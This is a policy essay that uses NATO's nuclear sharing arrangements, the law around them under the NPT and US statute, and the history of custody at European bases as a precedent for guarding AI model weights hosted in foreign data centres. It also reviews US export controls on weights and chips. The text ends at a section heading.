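# NATO nuclear sharing as a precedent for hosting AI weights abroad

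## American bombs in Europe and AI weights in foreign data centres

Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangement, allies without nuclear weapons of their own host American nuclear bombs and train to deliver them in war. The first American warheads reached Europe in September 1954, and about 100 bombs remain there, at air bases in five or perhaps six countries. The United States claims custody of them throughout peacetime, meaning that it holds the weapons and controls who can reach them, although they are on allies' land and, at most of the bases, close to aircraft that allied pilots would fly.

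AI companies now face a similar problem. The developers of the most capable models guard the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Some nevertheless run their models in data centres outside the United States. When an American company does this, it and the American government depend on guards, contracts and machinery in a country where another government makes the law. Nuclear sharing is one of the few long-running cases of a state trying to keep control of something dangerous under such conditions. The United States has relied on law, its own units stationed beside the weapons, coded locks and, formerly, launch arrangements that required two governments to act.

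### The bombs and their bases

The usual public source for the number of American bombs in Europe is the Nuclear Notebook, a column that researchers at the Federation of American Scientists write for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They work from budget documents, satellite images and private conversations with officials, so their figures are estimates. In *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 100 bombs are at six bases in five countries. All are B61-12s, guided gravity bombs with a yield of up to 50 kilotons. Another 80 to 100 are kept in the United States as a reserve.

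It is uncertain whether Britain now hosts American bombs. The United States withdrew its bombs from the air base at Lakenheath in about 2007 and has since been rebuilding the storage there. A flight in 2025 looked like a weapons shipment, but Kristensen and colleagues note that the infrastructure required for a nuclear mission was unfinished. They expect about 20 bombs at Lakenheath once the work is complete, which would bring the European total to 120. *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda's (2026) chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, therefore gives ranges of 100 to 120 bombs, six or seven bases, and five or six states. News reports often list Britain as a host without mentioning the uncertainty.

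Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023) broke the total down by base in an earlier edition of the column, *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*. The overall estimate has not changed since.

| Base | Host | Bombs (2023 estimate) | Pilots who would carry them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian |
| Volkel | Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch |
| Büchel | Germany | 10–15 | German |
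| Ghedi | Italy | 10–15 | Italian |
| Aviano | Italy | 20–30 | American |
| Incirlik | Turkey | 20–30 | American, or Turkish in a contingency |

On these figures, host-country pilots would carry roughly half of the bombs. The bombs are stored in vaults built into the concrete floors of aircraft shelters. Each vault holds up to four bombs and has a lift to raise them. Kleine Brogel has eleven vaults, enough for 44 bombs, or about three times as many as it probably holds. The spare capacity is left over from a much larger deployment. The United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe at the peak in 1971, 480 in 2000 and about 180 in 2007.

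NATO calls the planes dual-capable aircraft because they can carry conventional or nuclear bombs. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands are all moving to the American F-35A for this role. Turkey is not, and it does not let the United States base its own aircraft permanently at Incirlik, so in a crisis American planes would have to fly in and collect the bombs. Greece keeps a reserve squadron for the mission but hosts no weapons. Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35As and join the mission. The allies rehearse every year in an exercise called Steadfast Noon, which involved 71 aircraft and 14 countries in 2025.

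Only the American president can authorise the use of these bombs. A NATO factsheet from 2022 adds two further conditions, approval by the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation by the British prime minister. Kristensen and colleagues found it unclear in 2023 why American weapons would need British authorisation, and they doubted that so much consultation would be practical in a war. They also corrected the common misconception that sharing means handing bombs or launch authority to allies. Allies receive neither in peacetime. Under the wartime plan, the American squadron at a host's base would, if ordered, give the host's air force the bombs its pilots would carry, and American custody of those bombs would end.

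### Talks on new hosts

On 2 June 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing three unnamed people, reported that American officials were discussing nuclear deployments in more NATO countries. According to *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026), the talks ran through NATO channels and centred on dual-capable aircraft, Poland and the Baltic states had shown the most interest, and no agreement was imminent.

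Poland and Lithuania quickly confirmed part of the story. *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (Ciobanu, McNeil and Toropin, 2026) quotes Poland's deputy defence minister on talks meant to give his country an important role, and Lithuania's defence minister on discussions whose details he called classified. Poland denied any plan to host the weapons. Its position is coherent because a base can host dual-capable aircraft without storing nuclear bombs, as Greece's case shows. Much of the press coverage treats hosting the aircraft and storing the bombs as the same thing.

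By August the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had named Poland, Finland and Lithuania as possible sites. bb.lv's *США рассматривают возможность размещения ядерного оружия в одной из стран Балтии* (2026), a Latvian news site's summary of that report, describes talks at an early stage with nothing decided. It adds that Finland's parliament removed a legal ban on hosting and transit in June, while the Finnish authorities said they had no plans to take weapons. inSüdthüringen's *Abschreckung gegen Russland* reports that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, would not rule out more American weapons in Europe when a German news agency asked him in July. The headline of Sözcü's *NATO nükleer silah yerleştireceği üç ülkeyi seçti* says that NATO has already picked three countries, but the article does not support this. In the same article, Robert Peters, an American nuclear weapons expert,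 thinks another 100 to 150 bombs would be appropriate and could begin arriving within 24 months. Jim Stokes, formerly NATO's director of nuclear policy, disagrees, saying that bases in western Europe can do the military job without moving weapons so close to the Russian border.

### Weights, and why they travel

A trained AI model is a set of files containing billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights until the model predicts its training data well, and the weights then stay fixed. In inference, the process of using the model, a computer turns text into numbers, multiplies them through the weights layer by layer, and gets the next fragment of an answer. It repeats this for each fragment. A reply of a few hundred words takes hundreds of passes through the weights, so the chips running the model need the weights in their own fast memory.

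The comparison with nuclear sharing depends on that last fact. In practice, a data centre needs a complete working copy of a model to serve it. The copy is also small. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so custody matters only for closed models, whose developers sell the models' answers but keep the weights private.

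AI developers can serve foreign customers without hosting weights abroad. A customer in Berlin can send a question to a computer in Virginia, and the distance adds about a tenth of a second. Developers host weights abroad for other reasons. Banks, hospitals and government departments often want to keep their data within their own jurisdiction, and some must. Large data centres need hundreds of megawatts of electricity, which some countries can supply sooner than an American utility can. Some host governments also want advanced computing at home and will help pay for it.

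Cloud companies' service lists show that closed models already run outside the United States, but an entry for a foreign region sometimes means only that the region accepts requests and passes them to chips elsewhere. Offers that commit to processing requests in a particular place are better evidence. Microsoft has sold OpenAI's GPT-4o on those terms from Sweden, Amazon has sold Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Frankfurt and Tokyo, and Google has sold Gemini models with a commitment to process requests inside the European Union. By the reasoning above, such a commitment implies that the weights are there too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were frontier models in 2024 but are now well behind the frontier, and each new release has to be checked separately.

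In these cases an American company runs the data centre, in a country allied to the United States. Stargate UAE fits this pattern less closely. OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several partners announced it in May 2025 as a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, on a planned five-gigawatt campus. G42 builds it, and OpenAI and the American firm Oracle are to operate it. Its stated purpose is to give the Emirates their own computing capacity and to serve users across a wide region around the Gulf. The partners scheduled the first 200 megawatts for 2026, and in October 2025 G42 said construction was on schedule. For custody, the important question is whether OpenAI loads the weights of its strongest models onto those machines. Construction progress is little guide to that, because a site can run for years on weaker models.

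Stargate UAE resembles Büchel in that the host provides the ground and the outer fence while an American organisation operates what is inside. But the bombs at Büchel sit idle in their vaults, and everyone hopes they will stay there. A model in a foreign data centre cannot be protected by locking it away, because it earns money only by answering questions all day for thousands of customers.

### Four threats and three aims

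A government that hosts foreign bombs or weights controls the roads, the power supply and the police, and it can change its mind or lose office. Turkey's refusal to let American aircraft stay at Incirlik is a mild example of this leverage. A government hosting a data centre could go further and order local staff to open a server room, or pass a law that obliges them to.

An insider can act without a government's backing. At an air base, the insider could be a guard or a maintenance technician. The group of potential insiders is larger at a data centre because it includes the developer's engineers, the cloud operator's administrators and the local contractors who replace failed parts. Many of them need some access for the site to work.

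A third state's spies may recruit such an insider or break in over a network. Nobody can steal a bomb over a network, but this may well be the most likely way to steal weights, and the risk does not depend much on which country hosts them. Hosting abroad increases the danger of theft by a third state mainly by adding sites to defend and people whom spies could recruit.

Armed force poses two different threats. Soldiers might seize a site to take the weights, or an enemy might destroy it, as Iranian strikes on data centres have shown is possible. Destruction costs the owner money and interrupts service, but it does not give the attacker the weights, and the developer still has its own copy at home.

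How well a safeguard meets these threats depends on its purpose, and "control" can refer to at least three aims. The first is to keep possession, so that nobody else holds the bomb or the weights. The second is to prevent unauthorised use by someone who already holds them, which weapons engineers call use control and pursue partly through coded locks. The third is to keep the design secret, so that nobody else learns how to build such a bomb or model.

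One of these aims can fail while others are met. If a renegade unit steals a bomb that it cannot arm, the United States loses possession but keeps control of use, at least for a while, and its design secrets are safe until somebody takes the bomb apart. If a criminal steals a customer's password and uses a hosted model for forbidden work, use control has failed even though no weights have left the data centre. The United States already separates the aims in its agreements with allies. One kind of agreement covers the exchange of atomic information, and another covers the storage, custody and release of the bombs (Kristensen et al., 2023).

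The aims are more closely linked for weights than for bombs. A thief who copies a model's weights in readable form can generally use them at once, given enough chips, so losing possession usually means losing control of use as well. Design secrets are somewhat easier to protect. The weights reveal a good deal about the model's structure, but the developer can keep the training methods and data at home. A host that stole a model could therefore run and modify it without knowing how to train its successor. That is some comfort to a developer worried about competitors, but very little to one worried about what the present model can do in the wrong hands.

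### What nuclear analogies can bear

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. It sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Keeping one state's weapons on another state's soil is not one of the categories. The parallel between an air base and a data centre is therefore an inference from the two cases and has no established literature behind it.

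Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI, unlike a bomb, has uses across the whole economy. They add that software is hard to see and count, private companies lead the work, progress is fast, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these points but denies that they settle the matter, because most authors do not use the analogy as a template. Some take concepts from it, such as deterrence, or a warning about what fails. Others use it to open ambitious proposals to discussion, because statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered placing atomic energy under international control.

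Two of the works she covers bear directly on hosting. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical work and a high degree of trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information. He applies this lesson to proposals that include coded locks for AI. A host asked to accept sealed American machinery in its data centres, or an American developer asked to explain how the seals work, would face the same difficulty. Girish Sastry and colleagues compared the control of AI chips with the control of uranium, but argued that the spread of trained weights, once released, has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that rest on hardware.

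Hatz's defence of the analogy is persuasive for the uses she lists, but it helps less with custody. Asking whether American-style safeguards would keep weights safe in Abu Dhabi treats nuclear sharing as a template, so the similarity between bombs and weights matters and has to be checked for each safeguard. A legal claim to ownership may carry over almost unchanged. The daily count that confirms no bomb is missing from a vault would not, because counting servers does not show whether someone has copied the weights.

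## Who has legal custody

American law lets an ally host a nuclear bomb without receiving it. The distinction depends mostly on who holds the bomb and who can decide to use it, and very little on which country stores it. A statute, agreements with each host and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) all apply, though lawyers disagree about whether the treaty permits everything NATO plans to do. The United States wrote a rule for AI weights with some of the same features in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later.

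### The Atomic Energy Act and the agreements with hosts

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to transfer, export or possess an atomic weapon without the government's authority. The president may direct the delivery of weapons to the Defense Department, but the act gives him no power to give a complete weapon to an ally. American airmen can therefore take a bomb to Kleine Brogel in Belgium and keep it there in American custody for decades, but they could not give it to the Belgian air force in peacetime.

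The act allows much more sharing of information. The president may share secret nuclear data with an ally for defence planning, for training people to use atomic weapons and defend against them, for judging what an enemy can do, and for building aircraft or missiles that can carry American weapons. He must first decide that this poses no unreasonable risk, and the agreement has to go before Congress. Congress widened these powers in 1958. Colangelo (2025), in *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law*, recalls that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles testified to Congress on the amendments that the warheads in Europe needed to stay in American custody. A Dutch pilot can therefore learn to drop a B61, and the Netherlands can own an aircraft wired to carry one, but the bomb remains American.

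Agreements with each host put these powers into practice, and Kristensen and colleagues describe three kinds. An atomic cooperation agreement governs the exchange of atomic information. One example, the 1958 agreement between the United States and Britain, also covers nuclear materials and technology. An atomic stockpile agreement governs the bombs' entry into the country, storage, custody, security, safety, and release in war. Under it, a service-level agreement between the two countries' armed services sets out the detailed procedures. The details are highly classified, but some code names are public, including Pine Cone for Belgium and Toolchest for Germany.

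Under these agreements, the United States can have custody of the weapons without guarding them. NATO's first stockpile arrangement, from December 1957, required an American custodian to stay with the weapons but made the host country responsible for their security. Outsiders can do little to check what the agreements contain, and even Congress has had trouble. In 1960, its inspectors found that the Pentagon had made some of the agreements without notifying Congress.

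### The wording of the treaty

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and Russia. The five countries that now host American bombs all belong to it as non-nuclear-weapon states.

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars each nuclear-weapon state from transferring nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, directly or indirectly "to any recipient whatsoever". It also bars these states from in any way assisting, encouraging or inducing a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to receive such weapons or devices, or control over them, from anyone, directly or indirectly. It also undertakes not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or receive help in making them.

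Neither article mentions stationing, so the dispute begins with the meaning of "transfer". If it means carrying something from one place to another, the United States breaks the treaty whenever it flies a new bomb into Büchel. But the word can also mean handing over possession or control, and a bomb that Americans still hold has not been transferred in that sense. "Control" is also ambiguous. Belgium and the other hosts sit on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, and whether a say in policy counts as control depends on how much influence the word implies.

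Hood (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Auckland, concludes in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* that the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words cannot settle whether stationing, training or joint planning is lawful. She considers one textual argument for the stricter reading but does not think it decides the question. Article I lists the transfer of weapons and the transfer of control separately, which might suggest that moving a weapon is enough to violate it. But the drafters may only have wanted to cover two cases: handing over a weapon together with control of it, and handing over control alone.

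### What the negotiators understood

When the text is unclear, lawyers turn to the negotiations, most of which took place in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament. NATO states wanted to ban only an independent ability to fire nuclear weapons. They wanted to keep their existing arrangements and to allow for a multilateral force, in which the allies would jointly man and command nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union opposed joint control, but its proposals allowed a nuclear power to station weapons abroad under its own command. India, Burma, Mexico and Poland wanted a ban that covered stationing too. By April 1966 the committee was making no progress, and it left the two articles to the United States and the Soviet Union.

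The United States dropped the multilateral force in the bilateral talks. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Soviets made clear in 1966 that consultation, planning and training within NATO did not concern them, and the Americans promised never to give up their veto over the launch of their own weapons. In Hood's less cordial account of the drafting, the American negotiators knew Moscow would not expressly approve NATO's arrangements, so they looked for ambiguous words both sides could accept.

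On 28 April 1967 the United States set out in writing its interpretation of the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. It held that the treaty covered bombs and warheads but not the means of delivering them, so an ally could own nuclear-capable aircraft. It also held that deploying American weapons on allied territory involved no transfer of the weapons or of control over them "unless and until a decision were made to go to war".

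Colangelo, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, thinks the American reading of "transfer" and "control" is correct because of how the Soviets reacted to it. He relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose standard rules for reading treaties give a word a special meaning if the parties intended one. Moscow knew the American interpretation and did not contradict it in public, and international law can treat such silence as acceptance. He also quotes a State Department telegram in which the Soviets, though not enthusiastic about some of the American interpretations, agree that whatever the treaty does not prohibit is permitted. But his citation dates the telegram to January 1967, three months before the written interpretation, so it shows what Moscow thought of the American position at that stage and cannot be a reply to the later document.

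Hood is less sure that Moscow accepted the American interpretations. She and Colangelo both use an April 1968 letter from Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach to the secretary of defense. Colangelo cites Katzenbach's remark that Washington had heard nothing to suggest the Soviets would contradict those interpretations. Hood points out that Katzenbach added that this did not mean they would agree, and that he thought Moscow "could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations". The Americans had also warned the Soviets that open opposition would cause a very serious problem, so Soviet silence is harder to read as consent.

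The other signatories are a bigger difficulty for Colangelo, who gives most weight to the two principal negotiators. Hood replies that a negotiating record counts only if it shows an understanding common to all the negotiating states. The United States shared its interpretation with its NATO allies and, by one account, with some "key delegations", but deliberately waited to publish it until eight days after the treaty opened for signature. By then 56 states had signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country was among those that had signed without knowing about it.

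Hood's argument is stronger, since two governments cannot privately decide what a treaty means for its other signatories. But her evidence does not show that the treaty forbade stationing weapons abroad. India complained during the negotiations that the final text did not try to address stationing or the training of other countries' forces to use the weapons, and Mauritius made a similar complaint about storage in 1968. Both countries evidently thought the treaty left a gap.

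### Whether the treaty binds in war

The American answer of 1967 also made the much bolder claim that "the treaty would no longer be controlling" once a decision to go to war had been made. NATO's plan needs an argument like this because American custody would end when the weapons were handed over to allied pilots in wartime.

Hood thinks the law settles only one part of the dispute, whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty still applies in wartime, and that NATO is wrong on it. Nothing in the treaty suspends it in wartime. Article X lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the state must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. The drafters therefore provided for emergencies by letting each state decide whether to leave. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded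 in 2011 that armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty. At the treaty's 1985 review conference, the parties agreed that strict observance of Articles I and II was central to preventing further proliferation "under any circumstances".

Defenders of NATO's plan would not gain much legally by replying that a nuclear war is so far outside the treaty's purpose that nobody could expect the treaty to hold. That may be realistic as a prediction, since a government under nuclear attack is unlikely to consult Article X. But the American wording refers to any decision to go to war, including a conventional one, and the allies train for the handover every year while the treaty is plainly in force.

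Colangelo repeats the American answer on war without examining it separately. He concedes that the peacetime case has weaknesses, because a host that can refuse a launch from its territory seems to have some control, and an allied pilot carrying the bomb seems to have a great deal.

### Objections since 1968

For years Washington and Moscow did not quarrel openly over nuclear sharing at the treaty's five-yearly review conferences. The first conference, in 1975, declared that all parties had faithfully observed Articles I and II, when both powers were openly stationing weapons abroad. Colangelo dates the growth of the debate to 1995, but Hood finds earlier objections in the conference records. Morocco doubted in 1980 that deployment on other states' territory was compatible with Article I, and Sri Lanka said in 1985 that the transfer itself was a breach. In 1995 the Philippines asked the Netherlands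 whether it was a nuclear-weapon state. In 2022 the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents a large share of the treaty's members, called nuclear sharing a clear violation.

Russia's objections have received more attention, but its own conduct has weakened them. In 2015 it told the review conference that NATO broke both articles by training servicemen from non-nuclear states to use nuclear weapons and including them in nuclear planning. It repeated the charge in 2022. The following year it sent nuclear weapons to Belarus and trained Belarusian crews, and President Putin defended this by saying the United States had done the same for decades. Russia has also argued that Belarus is a special case because the two countries form a "Union State" with a single territory and a common military doctrine.

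Colangelo applies the Vienna Convention's tests and concludes that NATO's sharing arrangements comply with the NPT. He adds that Russia's arrangement with Belarus is therefore also lawful, unless Russia gives up ultimate authority over the weapons. President Lukashenko's claims that he can veto their use and that the weapons are "ours" would, if true, point to a violation. NATO's wartime handover is harder to justify under the same test, because the US president would authorise the strike but the United States would no longer hold the bomb.

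The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Colangelo's. Stationing nuclear weapons abroad under American custody is defensible, and most treaty members have tolerated it for half a century, though a substantial number have never accepted it. Handing the weapons to allies in wartime has a much weaker legal basis. Hood suggests that opponents stop arguing about Articles I and II and rely on Article VI, which obliges all parties to pursue nuclear disarmament in good faith.

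### The abandoned rule on weights

No treaty restricts the transfer of AI weights the way the NPT restricts the transfer of nuclear weapons. The closest thing is American export control, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created an export category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. The category covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, about five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

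A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Exceptions favoured companies headquartered in the United States or about 18 close allies, and most other applicants could expect a refusal. The rule also set security standards for storage, so that well-protected sites in many countries could hold the weights. A companion provision extended American jurisdiction to some weights that companies abroad produced with American chips.

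Under the US interpretation of the NPT, flying a bomb to Belgium is not a transfer as long as Americans keep control of it. But under export law, copying weights to a server in Belgium is ordinarily an export, even if the developer's own staff run the server. The Diffusion Rule's exceptions made control relevant again, because whether the export could go ahead depended largely on where the owner was headquartered and how secure the site was.

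An older provision of the export regulations comes closer to the nuclear idea of custody. A company may store suitably encrypted technology in most foreign countries without this counting as an export, provided nobody else gets the means to decrypt it. This would work well for a backup copy of the weights but poorly for a model in use, because the chips have to decrypt the weights before computing with them.

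The control on weights never took practical effect. BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed most of it, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the confusion the delay caused over which parts still applied. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the removal included the companion provision on weights from abroad.

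### What controls weights now

American export rules no longer have a category for AI weights. General restrictions still apply, so a company needs a licence to send weights to an embargoed country, a blacklisted buyer or a weapons programme. The US government can also act against particular models, and in June 2026 it issued an order against two of Anthropic's. Otherwise, a developer is largely free to put its closed weights on a server in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi without asking permission.

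The government controls the chips more firmly. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed licences before November 2026. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule aimed at companies that rent computing power in a third country when they cannot import it. The rule took effect four days later. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that firms headquartered in China had been able to do this in parts of South-East Asia.

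Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of BIS's measure of chip performance, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of a large data centre. Separate sites count together if they share work as a single system. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the requirement also applies to data-centre operators that had no part in importing the chips, and that sites run by American companies are not exempt.

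Whether this rule applies depends on who uses the computing power, regardless of where the weights are. An American developer that serves European banks from Abu Dhabi is outside the new control, however valuable the model on its servers, but might come under it by serving Chinese companies. WilmerHale warns that the rule can cover a data centre if a permitted customer goes on to train or provide AI models for a restricted one.

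The rule may not last in this form. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. It had also backed a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over remote access. WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorises every part of the rule. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

The rule's requirements also depend on who the recipient is. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's summary also includes the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale list only the five, perhaps because exports of advanced chips to the Emirates had required licences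 since 2023. The exception for preapproved entities is the closest current American rules come to naming trusted custodians abroad, but the government has approved those entities to hold chips, not AI weights.

The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* reports that the Emirates were also among nine American partners that made a political pledge in November 2026 to safeguard sensitive AI technology. The article mentions the pledge in one sentence and gives no terms. The pledge may lead to a more detailed agreement, but a general pledge does not determine who may enter a server room or what happens if a court orders a copy of the disks. For now, it is more practical for Washington to protect weights abroad by attaching conditions to chip licences, since a developer needs the chips before it can run a large model in Abu Dhabi.

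### The owner is a company

The United States owns the B61 bombs stored in Europe. NATO owns none of them, and the officer in charge of a vault has no private interest in its contents. A developer's weights are company property, which the company protects mainly through contracts and trade-secret law because it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. Unlike anyone in the chain of custody for a B61, the company is free to license its weights to a customer, move them to another country or, in most cases, publish them.

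Washington can influence the owner only from outside, through licences, contracts and taxes. The National reported on one such attempt, President Trump's threat in November 2026 to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. The government and the developer may also want different things from a site. A developer losing customers to a competitor has reason to accept terms from the host that Washington would refuse.

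Private ownership also weakens the owner's position in the host country. Under international law, a state's military property abroad is generally immune from seizure by the host's courts, but a company's servers are not, and its local subsidiary must obey local orders. If the host's police took a disk holding the weights, the developer could sue for the loss of a trade secret, but only afterwards and probably in that country's courts.

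A host can agree to give up some of these powers. In 2017 Luxembourg agreed to treat a data centre holding copies of Estonian government records much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search it without Estonia's permission. Estonia owned the data, so the arrangement was between two states. Extending it to a company's weights would be a larger concession, because the host would put a private business partly beyond the reach of its police.

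### An agreement for hosted weights

Governments might divide up the problem along the lines of the three layers of nuclear agreement. The right-hand column of this table is extrapolated from those agreements and does not describe an existing or proposed treaty.

| Nuclear agreement | What it governs | A counterpart for weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic cooperation | Exchange of atomic information | What the host may learn about the model's dangers and the site's safeguards, and which training methods and design details stay secret |
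| Atomic stockpile | Entry, storage, custody, security, safety and release of the bombs | Which models may enter, who may hold readable copies, who guards the site, and which search and seizure powers the host gives up |
| Service-level | Detailed procedures between the armed services | Procedures for the developer, the data-centre operator and the host's security services, such as how to destroy a failed disk or report a break-in |

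The information-sharing agreement is probably the easiest part to write. Governments already exchange secrets under such agreements, and a host has a fair claim to know what a model on its territory could do if someone stole it. The procedures would take more work, but many would resemble those in the contracts that cloud companies sign with banks and defence ministries.

The stockpile layer is harder to copy. A nuclear stockpile agreement is between two governments, one of which owns the bombs. In an agreement about weights, Washington would be making promises about a developer's property. It would need either the developer's signature or a legal power over the weights, and the general power it had drafted for that purpose was removed from the regulations along with 4E091. Conditions on chip licences could partly replace that power, but only where the site depends on chips that need a licence.

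An agreement to host weights would need its own clause on release. A stockpile agreement provides for the United States to release the bombs in war, while no developer would plan to hand its weights to a host. But a host in a national emergency might claim that it needed the model for its defence, so the agreement could state that no emergency, including war, gives the host a right to the weights. That would avoid the difficulty the United States has with the NPT, where its claim of custody depends on a treaty that it says stops binding it once war begins.

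## The American units that guard the weapons

The American legal case for nuclear sharing depends on the factual claim that Americans hold the bombs until the president releases them. The four bases where only allied pilots would carry the bombs each have a US Air Force munitions support squadron (MUNSS) that holds them. The 701st is at Kleine Brogel, the 702nd at Büchel, the 703rd at Volkel and the 704th at Ghedi. Kristensen (2005), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe*, put each squadron at about 110 people. If that is still right, each base has seven to eleven Americans per bomb. At Aviano and Incirlik, larger American units hold the bombs.

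### From the vault to the aircraft

The vaults under the aircraft shelters are steel structures in reinforced concrete pits, with sensors in the concrete to detect break-ins. Each vault holds up to four bombs, two on each level of its lift. In 2005, Büchel, Volkel, Ghedi and Kleine Brogel had 11 vaults each. Aviano had 18, with room for 72 bombs, and Incirlik had 25, with room for 100.

Before it had vaults, the Air Force kept the bombs in bunkers inside a fenced compound and drove them to the aircraft. Büchel got the first working vaults in 1990 and Incirlik the last in 1998. The Air Force argued that spreading the bombs among the aircraft shelters made them harder for an enemy to destroy or track and quicker to load. But Kristensen points out that at the four allied bases the bombs now lie beneath buildings that the host's air force uses every day, close to aircraft fuel and conventional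 munitions. The vaults therefore normally stay shut. Foreign arms inspectors visiting under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe could enter a shelter only if its vault was down and locked. Otherwise the Americans brought the aircraft outside and kept the inspectors out.

When the squadron opens a vault, the two-person rule applies. Nobody may be alone with a bomb, and each of the two must know enough about the work to notice mistakes or sabotage by the other. For routine servicing, the squadron parks a maintenance truck inside the shelter and works on the bomb there.

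The host's forces guard the base around the shelters and would send reinforcements if someone attacked it. Before the wartime handover, the American squadron would check that the president's release order was genuine and raise the bomb from its vault. American custody would end with the handover, while the aircraft was still on the ground.

### The 1960 inspection

Custody was much looser when NATO expected to fight at a few minutes' notice. By 1960 the alliance kept some allied aircraft on Quick Reaction Alert, ready to take off within fifteen minutes with American nuclear bombs on board. Yet in January 1958 General Herbert Loper of the Pentagon had told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme, that allies might load the other parts of a weapon but Americans would hold the nuclear component until the president authorised its delivery. Ramey, who ran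 the committee's staff, discussed the discrepancy in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. He argued that once complete American warheads sat on allied missiles, the United States had at most joint custody of them.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sent Chet Holifield and four other members of Congress to inspect more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, went with them. At a later hearing of the committee, Holifield, its chairman, said that the inspection took place in November and December and that the committee had asked two consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to study electronic locks.

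On 15 February 1961, Holifield wrote to the new president, John F. Kennedy, for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), warning of accidental detonation and unauthorised use under what he called a "fictional" custody system. The full study described the legality of the alert procedures under American law as doubtful. It recommended at least two American guards for every weapon in transit, whatever the host provided, and American vehicles for removing warheads in an emergency. It also recommended against building missile sites in Turkey, which it described as vulnerable and politically unstable. For the longer term, it listed six possible arrangements, from complete American possession to giving the weapons to individual allies.

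The best-known story from the trip is about a single American sentry, and versions of it differ. Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* reprints one in which a German or Turkish aircraft stood on the runway, armed and ready, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old with a carbine. That version comes with the caveat that its exact details are hazy.

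Gizmodo gives the version that Agnew, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told years later. He remembered asking the young soldier guarding German fighter-bombers what he would do if the German pilots ran out to their planes to take off without permission. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

Sixteen months later, in April 1962, a government survey party at a German base found one American with each armed aircraft, while the pilots waited in a building inside the fence. That fits Agnew's version better than the one with a pilot already in the cockpit. But the American carried a pistol, and a German guard with a machine pistol stood almost beside him. The party may have visited a different base, and practice may have changed in the meantime, so we can't tell from the survey which country or which gun the story should have. The survey does make the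 main point credible, which is that one lightly armed American stood between an ally's pilots and a usable nuclear bomb.

### Custodians who were not guards

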